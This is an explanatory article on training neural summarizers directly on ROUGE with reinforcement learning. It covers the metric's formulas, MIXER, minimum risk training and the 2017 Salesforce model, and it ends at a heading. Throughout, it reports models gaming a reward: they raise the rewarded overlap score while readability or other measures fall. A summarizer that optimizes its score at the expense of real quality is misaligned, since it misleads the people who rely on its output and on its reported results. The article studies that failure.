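# Training abstractive summarizers on ROUGE and the loss of readability

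## How ROUGE scores a summary and how a model is trained on the score

Automatic summarization is the task of producing a short text that keeps the main information of a longer one. Researchers usually grade summarizers with ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of scores that count the words and phrases a machine's summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups also trained summarizers on the score. A neural network wrote summaries, software computed their ROUGE scores, and an algorithm adjusted the network to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The scores rose, but in the best-known of these experiments, human raters found the summaries from the network trained on ROUGE alone the least readable.

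### Extractive and abstractive summarizers

An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the article, while an abstractive summarizer generates its own wording. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) notes that copying large chunks is easier because it ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but that only an abstractive system can paraphrase and generalize. A summary made of a journalist's sentences may be disjointed, but each sentence is well formed. An abstractive system can also write badly formed sentences, which makes its summaries harder to read.

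Most abstractive systems of those years were encoder-decoder networks. The encoder reads the article word by word and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The decoder then writes the summary from left to right. At each step it takes the previous word of the summary, computes attention weights over the words of the article, adds up the article's vectors in proportion to those weights, and uses the result to produce a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary.

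A fixed vocabulary is awkward for news, which is full of names. In one of See and colleagues' examples, a plain encoder-decoder could not produce the name of Nigeria's president-elect, Muhammadu Buhari, and printed a placeholder for unknown words instead. It also put "destabilize" where the article had the rarer "thwart", and so announced that his administration would destabilize the country's economy. The remedy was a copying mechanism. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, had given the decoder an either-or switch between generating a word and pointing at one in the article; See and colleagues made the switch gradual:

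$$P(w) = \lambda\,V(w) + (1-\lambda)\,A(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability that the next word is $w$, $V(w)$ is its ordinary vocabulary probability, $A(w)$ is the total attention weight on its occurrences in the article, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the network copies the next word from the article.

A model with such a switch can be more or less abstractive. On test articles, $\lambda$ averaged only 0.17, and the finished model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written reference summaries.

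### ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L

Lin (2004) presented ROUGE at a workshop in Barcelona, along with software that researchers could download free. Its basic unit is the n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive words. Let $c(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate (the machine's summary) and $c^*(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference. The number of matches is

$$M_n = \sum_g \min\big(c(g),\, c^*(g)\big)$$

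and three quantities follow from it:

$$R_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{n-grams in the candidate}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

Recall, $R_n$, is the share of the reference's $n$-grams that also appear in the candidate. Precision, $P_n$, is the share of the candidate's $n$-grams that match the reference. The minimum in the first formula keeps repetition from raising the score. If the reference contains "the" twice, a third "the" in the candidate doesn't count as a match. ROUGE-1 counts single words ($n=1$), and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs ($n=2$).

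ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead, the longest string of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is $\ell$, recall is $\ell$ divided by the length of the reference, precision is $\ell$ divided by the length of the candidate, and $F_1$ combines them as before. (For summaries of several sentences the software makes the comparison sentence by sentence.)

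Although "recall-oriented" is part of ROUGE's name, papers on neural summarization normally report $F_1$, multiplied by 100. Nallapati and colleagues explain that recall over a full summary unfairly favours longer summaries, and that the earlier fix, cutting every summary to a fixed length, required a limit that varied between datasets. $F_1$ penalizes padding without a length limit.

In an invented example, the reference summary is "the storm closed the harbour for two days", which has eight words and seven word pairs. The candidate summary is "the harbour stayed closed for two days", which has seven words and six pairs.

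Six of the candidate's words occur in the reference, all except "stayed". Precision is 6/7, recall is 6/8, and ROUGE-1 comes to 80.0. Three of its pairs match ("the harbour", "for two", "two days"), so precision is 3/6, recall is 3/7, and ROUGE-2 is 46.2. The longest common subsequence is "the harbour for two days", five words, because "closed" comes before "harbour" in the reference and after it in the candidate. That gives 5/7 and 5/8, and a ROUGE-L of 66.7. Here is the same candidate with its words in other orders, and then with two of them missing:

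| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the harbour stayed closed for two days | 80.0 | 46.2 | 66.7 |
| days two for closed stayed harbour the | 80.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| for two days the harbour stayed closed | 80.0 | 46.2 | 40.0 |
| the harbour for two days | 76.9 | 72.7 | 76.9 |

Reversing the sentence leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, since it counts single words regardless of order. ROUGE-2 falls to zero and ROUGE-L by more than half. These results are sensible, but the third row is grammatical and still loses 26.7 points of ROUGE-L for putting the time first. The last row has no verb, yet it beats the grammatical original by a wide margin on ROUGE-2 and by ten points on ROUGE-L, because dropping "stayed closed" removes one word that did not match and another that was in the wrong place.

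Lin's slides describe the versions with $n$ above 1 as estimating fluency, and the second row weakly supports this. But a matching pair shows only that two adjacent words also appear together in the reference, not that they fit the words around them. Lin's own example shows a similar limitation. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, though they report opposite events. ROUGE-L scores the first candidate higher because it has three matching words in order, while the second has two.

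The score also depends on settings. The best-known experiment, in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), computed $F_1$ with a stemmer, which strips word endings so that "killed" matches "kill". Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that they routinely left out such details, that differences in protocol changed the scores, and that thousands of papers relied on nonstandard software whose defects produced wrong numbers. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons between papers. Such metrics remain popular nonetheless, which *References Matter* (2025) attributes to their simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and ease of adaptation to other languages.

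### Likelihood training

Before anyone rewarded a summarizer for its ROUGE score, the standard method was to train it to predict the reference summary one word at a time. Write $x$ for the article and $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_T$ for the words of the reference. At step $t$ the decoder receives the article and the first $t-1$ words of the reference and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss adds up how improbable the actual reference words were:

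$$L_{\text{ml}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},\,x\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable parameters. A reference word with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that make the total smaller. A network trained only in this way is a likelihood-only model (the papers write ML, for maximum likelihood).

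In effect, the network becomes a language model conditioned on an article, and it learns a good deal about which words can follow which. But the loss depends on the exact wording of the reference. If the reference has "closed" and the network puts nearly all its probability on "shut", the loss is as high as if it had favoured an unrelated word. Paulus and colleagues also point out that an article has many valid summaries, with different phrasing and sentence orders. Unlike the likelihood loss, ROUGE allows for some of this variation.

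During training, the decoder always continues from the correct words of the reference, but when it generates a summary, it continues from its own previous words, including any mistakes. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias and warned that early errors quickly accumulate.

*Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a survey by Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020), lists a second mismatch alongside the first. Researchers trained models on likelihood but judged the results by ROUGE. Training directly on ROUGE looked like a way to deal with both mismatches.

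### Training on the score itself

Gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, cannot optimize ROUGE directly because ROUGE has no usable slope. The procedure adjusts each parameter according to whether a small increase would make the objective better or worse. The likelihood loss has a usable slope because probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, but ROUGE is a count over finished words. Suppose the network always writes its most probable word, and a small change to one parameter moves the probability of "harbour" from 0.41 to 0.42. The network still writes the same words, so the score stays the same. A larger change eventually changes one of the words, and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

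Trying out all possible summaries is hopeless too. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ different texts of just ten words.

The policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, gets round this by changing what is maximized. In place of the score of one summary, take the average score of all the summaries the network might write, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$$

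The reward $r(y)$ is the ROUGE score of summary $y$ against the reference. For any given $y$ it is a fixed number, which nobody needs to differentiate. Only the probability $p_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters, and that is smooth. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$$

This is again an average over the network's own summaries, so a sample can estimate it. In practice the network writes a single summary $y^s$ by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities, the software scores it, and the update follows the direction

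$$\big(r(y^s) - b\big)\,\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},\,x\big)$$

The sum on the right is the change in parameters that would make each word of the sampled summary more probable. The bracket on the left sets the size and sign of the step. The baseline $b$ is a rough estimate of the score to expect on this article. The step makes a sample more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

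Without a baseline, training would push up the probability of every sample with any overlap, and the network would have to learn from differences in the size of the pushes. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, explain why subtracting a baseline $b$ does not change the expected direction of the update. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled words, its average contribution is $b\sum_y\nabla p_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting $b$ can also considerably reduce how much the update varies from sample to sample. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict the baseline. Rennie and colleagues instead used the score of the network's output when it always picks the most probable word. Paulus and colleagues adopted this "self-critical"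 variant.

With ROUGE-L as the reward and a baseline of 50, the rule gives the toy sentence "The harbour stayed closed for two days" a weight of +16.7 and its reversal a weight of −23.3, as it should. But it gives the verbless "the harbour for two days" +26.9, the largest weight of all.

If the reference replaces the sampled summary and the bracket is set to 1, the formula becomes the likelihood gradient. Ranzato and colleagues describe the sampled word as a surrogate target. The network trains on its own output as though it were the reference, with a weight that depends on the score. This removes exposure bias, but it also means that a single number, computed at the end, applies to every word in the summary, whether or not that word raised the score.

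The method works only when training starts from a reasonably good model. A network with random parameters produces random words, so nearly all its samples score close to zero and there is little to reinforce. Ranzato and colleagues never got training from random parameters to converge in a reasonable time. At each step, one of their likelihood-trained models was in effect choosing among roughly 50 plausible next words, while an untrained model chooses among about 10,000. The ROUGE-trained summarizers in this literature were therefore generally trained on likelihood first. Any fluency they had came from that first stage, and ROUGE training could preserve or reduce it.

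### CNN/Daily Mail and the first three sentences

Most of the experiments used one dataset, which was originally built for reading tests. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, which both print a few bullet points with each story. They made fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting a name from a bullet point. To stop a network from answering from general knowledge, they replaced names with arbitrary codes, so the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212" throughout one article. In 2016, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues put each story's bullet points back in their original order and treated the result as its summary.

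The version that Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. Other papers count a few hundred more or fewer training articles. After they cut long articles off at 800 tokens (words and punctuation marks), the average article had 632 tokens and the average reference summary had 53. Some groups used the anonymized version, in which codes replace names, and others used the original text.

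Each article has only one reference summary, which makes ROUGE harsher than it needs to be. In an example from See and colleagues, the reference for a CNN investigation into people smugglers reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be valid, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. An article in this dataset has dozens of sentences and many equally good choices of three or four highlights. See and colleagues conclude that ROUGE favours the safe strategies of taking what comes first and keeping the original phrasing.

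The safest strategy of all is to copy the article's first three sentences and stop, which papers call the Lead-3 baseline. It involves no learning whatever. Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou (2016), in *SummaRuNNer*, measured it on the anonymized version at 39.2 for ROUGE-1, 15.7 for ROUGE-2 and 35.5 for ROUGE-L. Their own trained extractive system, the SummaRuNNer of the title, barely improved on that, and the abstractive network of 2016 fell well short:

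| System | Version of the text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | anonymized | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 |
| SummaRuNNer (extractive) | anonymized | 39.6 | 16.2 | 35.3 |
| Best abstractive network of 2016 | anonymized | 35.46 | 13.30 | 32.65 |
| First three sentences | original | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Copying network of 2017 | original | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |

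The baseline scores well partly because news articles put the important facts first. See and colleagues, whose copying network and baseline are in the last two rows, got higher scores when they gave the network the first 400 tokens of each article instead of the first 800.

Each version of the text needs its own baseline. The same three sentences score about one point higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and two points higher on ROUGE-2, when the names are intact, possibly because a name of several words yields several matches where a code yields one. The copying network's ROUGE-1 of 39.53 on original text is below the original-text baseline of 40.34, though it is above the anonymized baseline of 39.2.

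## Before 2017: systems tuned to ROUGE and the first summarizer trained on it by reinforcement

### The Document Understanding Conference, 2005 to 2007

Almost a decade before the 2017 experiment, researchers had evidence that a machine could match people on ROUGE and still write much worse summaries. The evidence came from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups ran their summarizers on the same material and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) graded the output. Conroy and Dang analysed the grades from 2005 to 2007 in *Mind the Gap* (2008).

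For each topic, a summarizer received one or more questions and 25 to 50 news articles, and had to answer in at most 250 words. There were 50 topics in 2005, 50 in 2006, and 45 in 2007. Ten NIST assessors wrote the human summaries, four per topic. Assessors then graded all the summaries, human and machine, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Five of the grades were for language: grammaticality, non-redundancy, clarity of reference, focus, and structure. A sixth, "content responsiveness", was for how much of the requested information the summary supplied. Bad writing was supposed to lower this grade only where it made the information harder to understand.

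Across systems, ROUGE-2 tracked content responsiveness closely, with a linear correlation of about 0.94 in 2005, 0.83 in 2006 and 0.88 in 2007. But these figures compare each system's average over all the topics, which smooths out errors on single summaries, whereas reinforcement learning rewards single summaries. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found that ROUGE-L agreed well with human judgments of whole systems on a question-answering task, but that the correlation over one system's individual answers was only 0.31.

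The DUC systems' ROUGE scores rose over the three years until the best systems were statistically level with the human summarizers, but every system stayed significantly below the humans on content responsiveness. Conroy and Dang call this difference between the two measures a "metric gap", and it grew more pronounced as the systems improved. In 2007, human summaries averaged 4.65 for responsiveness when graded by someone other than their author, while typical systems averaged roughly 2.5 to 2.8. Assessors favoured their own summaries, which averaged 4.87, but this bias was small compared with the gap of about two points between humans and systems.

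Part of the gap came from the writing. Many systems simply stopped at the word limit, in the middle of a sentence. Conroy and Dang compared the 2007 systems that did this with those that finished their last sentence:

| Systems in 2007 | Grammaticality | Content responsiveness | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 that ended with a complete sentence | 3.88 | 2.79 | 9.8 |
| 17 that ended with a fragment | 3.24 | 2.46 | 9.2 |

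The differences in the two human grades are statistically significant, but the difference in ROUGE-2 is not. The groups contain different systems, though, and a team that took care over its last sentence may have built a better summarizer in other ways. Even if the fragment explains the whole difference in responsiveness, that difference is a third of a point out of about two.

The other evidence on language varies from year to year. Among the 2007 systems, content responsiveness correlated with grammaticality at 0.60 and with focus at 0.71. In 2006 the figures were 0.33 and 0.41, and in 2005 neither correlation was significant. Conroy and Dang suspect that the 2007 assessors let the quality of the writing affect their content grades, because NIST had dropped a separate overall grade that year. Adding the human grades for grammar and focus to a blend of ROUGE scores raised the correlation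 with 2007 responsiveness to as much as 0.96 for human and system summaries together, compared with 0.91 for ROUGE-2 alone. For the systems alone, it rose only from 0.88 to about 0.91. So language accounts for some of the gap, but it's hard to say how much. Conroy and Dang also note that the human summaries often generalized, which automatic scores handle badly, whereas most of the systems were extractive.

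### The claim that teams tuned their systems to ROUGE

Chaganty and colleagues cite Conroy and Dang's 2008 paper for two claims it doesn't support: that DUC systems "were optimized for ROUGE" until their scores were indistinguishable from those of humans, and that human evaluation hardly improved in the meantime. Conroy and Dang never describe anyone optimizing a system for ROUGE, and they report that the systems' responsiveness grades also increased as a group over the years. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) paraphrases them more accurately, saying that some systems with high ROUGE scores did not get correspondingly high grades for language and responsiveness. Teams may well have tuned to ROUGE anyway, since NIST published it as an official score.

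Clearer cases come from just before the neural abstractive systems. In *Fear the REAPER* (2014), Rioux, Hasan and Chali used reinforcement learning to pick sentences for a summary. They built the reward from ROUGE's formulas but measured overlap with the source articles, not with human summaries. On the DUC 2004 data, their system scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.0 for the previous reinforcement learning system. Three people graded four of its summaries and gave them 3.67 out of 5 for grammaticality, but did not grade any other system for comparison. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Adaptive Single- and Multi-Document Summarization* (2015), Henß, Mieskes and Gurevych used ROUGE against human references. Each time their system added a sentence, its reward was the resulting increase in the score.

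Both systems were extractive, so a flawed reward could make them choose the wrong sentences or put them in a bad order, but it couldn't make them write an ungrammatical one.

### MIXER

An abstractive network has no such protection. The first one trained on ROUGE with reinforcement learning seems to be MIXER, which Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook published in 2015. The name stands for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. Cross-entropy is another term for the likelihood loss, and REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient algorithm.

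The "summaries" were headlines. The network read the first sentence of a news article and wrote a headline, which in the data averaged about ten words. With 179,414 sentence-headline pairs for training, the procedure was as follows:

1. For 20 passes through the data, the network trains on likelihood alone.
2. For the next five passes, it trains on likelihood for all but the last two words of each headline. It samples the last two words itself, software computes the ROUGE-2 score, and the policy gradient makes those two words more or less likely.
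3. For five more passes the network samples the last four words, then the last six, and so on until it writes the whole headline.

The gradual schedule keeps the early problem small. At the start of the second stage the network continues a headline that is correct up to the last two words, so its samples score fairly well, and any difference in score comes from those two words. By the end, the likelihood loss has disappeared and ROUGE is the only objective. (The mixed objective of 2017 is different, because it keeps both losses on the whole summary throughout.)

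Ranzato and colleagues tried to train a randomly initialized network with plain REINFORCE, which never converged, and with the two losses combined but no gradual schedule, which also failed. These results don't show that a network already trained on likelihood needs the schedule, and the ROUGE-only model of 2017 did without it.

MIXER scored 16.22 on ROUGE-2, against 13.01 for the likelihood-only model. Ranzato and colleagues also tested two methods that expose a network to its own predictions during training but never use ROUGE. One of them, Data As Demonstrator, sometimes feeds the network its own previous word but still demands the next word of the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the method teaches it to write "walk" again. It scored 12.18. The other method, which feeds back a weighted blend of the network's most probable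 words, scored 12.78. Since both were slightly worse than plain likelihood training, exposure bias was probably not the main thing holding back the headlines. (In German-English translation, Data As Demonstrator did help, and it came close to MIXER.)

### Training on ROUGE lowered BLEU

Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headlines with BLEU, the standard overlap score in machine translation. BLEU combines the precision of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four:

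$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(P_1P_2P_3P_4)^{1/4}$$

where $P_n$ is $n$-gram precision, as in ROUGE, and $B$ is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. They then trained a second version of MIXER with BLEU as the reward:

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, rewarded with ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER, rewarded with BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

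Training on ROUGE-2 lowered the model's BLEU score by more than a quarter. Training on BLEU raised both scores, with about two thirds of the ROUGE-2 gain that came from training on ROUGE-2 itself.

Length may explain part of this. This experiment measured ROUGE-2 as recall, which favours longer outputs, whereas later papers used $F_1$. A ten-word reference has nine pairs. A ten-word headline that matches three of them has a recall and precision of 33, while a 15-word headline that matches four has a recall of 44 but a precision of 29. A model trained on ROUGE-2 recall can therefore raise its score by writing longer headlines, even as its BLEU falls. Training on BLEU doesn't reward this, because extra words that don't match lower every precision in the formula.

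Ranzato and colleagues take the result to show that models should be trained on the metric used to test them. It also supports the conclusion that a large gain on the rewarded score can come with a loss on a similar score, so the gain alone is poor evidence of better text. The result doesn't show that the headlines became harder to read, because BLEU, like ROUGE, counts matching words, and a longer headline with lower precision may be perfectly grammatical.

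Only human readers could have settled that, and the paper has no human ratings. It does include a page of sample headlines, which the authors call anecdotal, and in several of them MIXER reads better than the likelihood-only model. For a story about Rudy Giuliani's private meeting with the Iraqi president, the likelihood-only model wrote that an unknown word "meets with president of iraqi president", while MIXER wrote "u.s. presidential candidate giuliani meets with iraqi president". Another MIXER headline misstates its article. The Greek prime minister had warned of bankruptcy if the country did not take radical measures, and the headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which is grammatical and shares much of the article's wording but presents a condition as a fact.

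Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2016 machine translation system by Wu and colleagues as a case where raising an overlap score led to worse human ratings.

### Minimum risk training for headlines

Ayana, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Headline Generation with Minimum Risk Training*, reached nearly the same objective by a different route. Minimum risk training comes from machine translation. It minimizes the expected loss over a model's possible outputs, and if the loss is the negative of the ROUGE score, this is the same as maximizing the expected score $J(\theta)$ of the policy gradient. The difference lies in the estimate. Where MIXER samples one headline at a time, this method collects a set $S$ of 100 candidate headlines per article and gives each a weight

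$$q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)^{\epsilon}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y')^{\epsilon}}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.005$. So small an exponent makes the weights almost equal. If one headline is a million times as probable as another, its weight is only 7% larger. For a fixed set, the training step then follows the direction

$$\epsilon\sum_{y\in S} q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y), \qquad \bar r=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\,r(y)$$

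This has the form of a policy gradient whose baseline is the average score of the set, so no separate model is needed to predict the baseline. As with MIXER, the network trains on likelihood first.

*Recent Advances on Neural Headline Generation* (Ayana, Shen and colleagues, 2017), a survey by the same group, describes a version of the procedure in which the set of headlines always includes the reference. Because the reference has a perfect score, training normally pushes its probability up the most. In effect, the ROUGE objective still includes some likelihood training.

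The scores rose on all three test sets (each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L):

| Test set | Likelihood only | Minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| DUC-2004, English, recall | 24.92 / 8.60 / 22.55 | 30.41 / 10.87 / 26.79 |
| Gigaword, English, $F_1$ | 32.67 / 15.23 / 30.56 | 36.54 / 16.59 / 33.44 |
| LCSTS, Chinese, $F_1$ | 34.9 / 23.3 / 32.7 | 38.2 / 25.2 / 35.4 |

The English models were trained on recall, so, as with MIXER, their gains might come from longer output. But the Gigaword row uses $F_1$, which penalizes padding, and still shows a gain of almost four points of ROUGE-1, so longer headlines can't explain the whole gain.

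Ayana and colleagues also tried three ROUGE variants as the reward on DUC-2004, and each raised all three ROUGE scores. Oddly, the best ROUGE-2 score came from training on ROUGE-L (10.87) rather than on ROUGE-2 itself (10.43). Because all three variants measured recall against the same references, this is a weaker test than the BLEU one, though its result looks more reassuring.

The 2016 paper has no human ratings either, only three hand-picked examples, which favour the ROUGE-trained model. For an article about José Saramago's Nobel prize, the likelihood-only model produced "Portuguese becomes Portuguese president to win the nobel prize for literature", while the ROUGE-trained one produced "Jose Saramago is the first writer in the Portuguese language to win Nobel". Another likelihood-only headline ends "in Alaska, Alaska", and Ayana and colleagues suggest that training on a sentence-level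 score helps to overcome such repetition. That may be true of headlines, which have about ten words, but the CNN/Daily Mail summaries that researchers turned to in 2017 were about five times as long.

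## 2017: the summarizer trained on ROUGE alone scores highest and reads worst

In May 2017 Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher, researchers at the software company Salesforce, used ROUGE to train a network to write summaries of several sentences. They first trained it on likelihood alone, then continued its training in two ways, once on ROUGE alone and once on ROUGE and likelihood together. Unlike the two groups that had trained headline generators on ROUGE, they also asked people to grade the results. Of the three models, the one whose training continued on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but readers gave it the lowest grades by a wide margin.

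### The network

Longer summaries brought repetition, a problem that headlines mostly avoid. *Your TLDR by an ai*, a Salesforce AI Research blog post by Paulus, Xiong and Socher dated 11 May 2017, shows a summary of an article about Tony Blair generated by a network without their improvements. In two of the summary's six sentences, Blair wants to emulate Shimon Peres, and in another two he wants "to be seeing someone when he took office in 1997".

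Their network is an encoder-decoder with a copying switch, much like the one See and colleagues built, plus two changes to the attention mechanism. The first makes it harder for the decoder to keep returning to the same part of the article. If $e_{ti}$ is the raw attention score of article word $i$ at step $t$, then from the second step on the network uses

$$e'_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{j<t}\exp(e_{ji})}$$

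and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two article words both have $\exp(e)=6$ at the second step, but at the first step one had 6 and the other had 1. The first word now gets 6/6 = 1 and the second gets 6/1 = 6, so the decoder turns to the word it has neglected.

The second change, intra-decoder attention, lets the decoder attend to its own earlier states, and so to what it has already written. It raised the likelihood-only model's ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail from 37.86 to 38.30, but lowered it on *New York Times* articles from 44.26 to 43.86. Paulus and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to summary length, since they had designed the mechanism for long outputs. They kept it only for CNN/Daily Mail.

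During likelihood training, the decoder received its own previous word instead of the reference's a quarter of the time. This is a mild form of Data As Demonstrator, the method that had slightly lowered ROUGE-2 in the 2015 headline experiment. The likelihood-only model therefore already had some practice continuing from its own words, and the next stage of training mostly added the new objective.

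All the models wrote their final summaries using beam search, extending the five most probable partial summaries in parallel instead of committing to one word at a time. They also used trigram blocking, which prevents any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary.

### Self-critical training

In the self-critical method that Rennie and colleagues developed for image captions, the network supplies its own baseline. For each article the decoder writes two summaries without seeing the reference. For the first, $y^s$, it draws each word at random according to its probabilities. For the second, $\hat y$, it always takes the most probable word, which is why researchers call this the greedy output. Software scores both, and the loss is

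$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x\big)$$

This is the earlier update rule with $b = r(\hat y)$ and the sign reversed, because training minimizes a loss. A sample that scores higher than the greedy output becomes more probable, one that scores lower becomes less probable, and a tie changes nothing.

Suppose that in one update the greedy output scores 0.38 on ROUGE-L (on a scale of 0 to 1) and the sample scores 0.44, so the sample's words get a weight of +0.06. At one position in the sample, the network gives "shut" a probability of 0.50, "closed" 0.30 and "open" 0.20, and the random draw produces "closed".

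The network computes these probabilities from raw scores, one per word. The log probability of "closed" rises by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for each unit added to the raw score of "closed". It falls by 0.50 for each unit added to that of "shut" and by 0.20 for "open". An update multiplies these three slopes by 0.06 and by a step size, here 10, which is far too large for real training but makes the change visible. The raw scores then move by +0.42, −0.30 and −0.12. The second line of the table gives the new probabilities, and the third line shows what would have happened if the same draw had been part of a sample that scored 0.32:

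| | "closed" | "shut" | "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After a sample that scores 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| After a sample that scores 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The word "closed" is the same in both cases, but its probability goes up or down with the score of the whole summary. If the better sample happened to end in a stray "The", that word got the +0.06 too. The method relies on averaging over many samples, so "closed" should become more likely only if summaries that contain it at that point tend to beat the greedy output.

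The greedy output gets harder to beat as the network improves, so a sample that was reinforced early in training may not be reinforced later. Rennie and colleagues also wanted the baseline to match what the system does at test time. Here the match is only approximate, because the summarizer produces its final summaries with beam search and trigram blocking.

Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-L as the reward after trying ROUGE-2, which often produced sentences that ended abruptly. The ROUGE-only and mixed models both started from the best likelihood-only parameters and trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the earlier rate. They differed only in that the mixed model kept the likelihood loss, with a very small nominal weight.

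### The ROUGE scores

The *New York Times* experiment used 589,284 articles for training and the 32,739 most recent ones for testing. These are the scores on both datasets:

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | *New York Times*: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-only | 38.30 / 14.81 / 35.49 | 44.26 / 27.43 / 40.41 |
| ROUGE-only | 41.16 / 15.75 / 39.08 | 47.22 / 30.51 / 43.27 |
| Mixed | 39.87 / 15.82 / 36.90 | 47.03 / 30.72 / 43.10 |

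On CNN/Daily Mail, training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-L, which was the reward, by 3.59 points and ROUGE-1 by 2.86. It raised ROUGE-2 by only 0.94 points, slightly less than mixed training did. This was a hint, before anyone read the summaries, that the ROUGE-only model had improved more at supplying the right words in the right order than at producing the right adjacent word pairs.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only half of the ROUGE-1 gain over earlier abstractive systems. The best abstractive network of 2016 scored 35.46, and the model trained on likelihood alone beat it by 2.84 points.

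The first three sentences of the article are a harder opponent. On the anonymized text they score 39.2, 15.7 and 35.5. The likelihood-only model falls short of them on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 and is level on ROUGE-L. Both models with ROUGE training come out ahead on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but their lead on ROUGE-2 is about a tenth of a point or less. (The baseline comes from another paper, so small differences mean little.)

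On the *New York Times* data, the ROUGE-only and mixed models score within about 0.2 points of each other on all three measures. On CNN/Daily Mail, dropping the likelihood loss raised ROUGE-L by another 2.18 points. Paulus and colleagues collected human ratings only for CNN/Daily Mail, so we can't tell whether the ROUGE-only model wrote better sentences on the *New York Times* data, where it had less of a lead.

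The paper gives no margins of error for its ROUGE scores. Pltrdy, an outside programmer who tried to rebuild the system, provides a rough guide in *About "A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization"*, a post on the forum for the translation toolkit OpenNMT. The scoring software gave 95% intervals of about 0.2 points either way on the CNN/Daily Mail test set. By that standard, the gains of one to three points are not due to which articles were in the test set, but the 0.07-point difference in ROUGE-2 between the ROUGE-only and mixed models could easily be. The intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

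The rebuilt system reached 37.37, 15.05 and 34.41, well short of the mixed model it was meant to copy and lower on ROUGE-1 than the original likelihood-only model. pltrdy reported trouble reproducing the results and added that training on ROUGE alone "raised some issues". This is weak evidence against the original numbers, because the reward was a product of the three ROUGE scores instead of ROUGE-L and some of the original techniques were missing. The commands in the post also start the mixed training at ten times the original learning rate and from an untrained network, which gives the policy gradient little to reinforce.

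### Two rounds of human ratings

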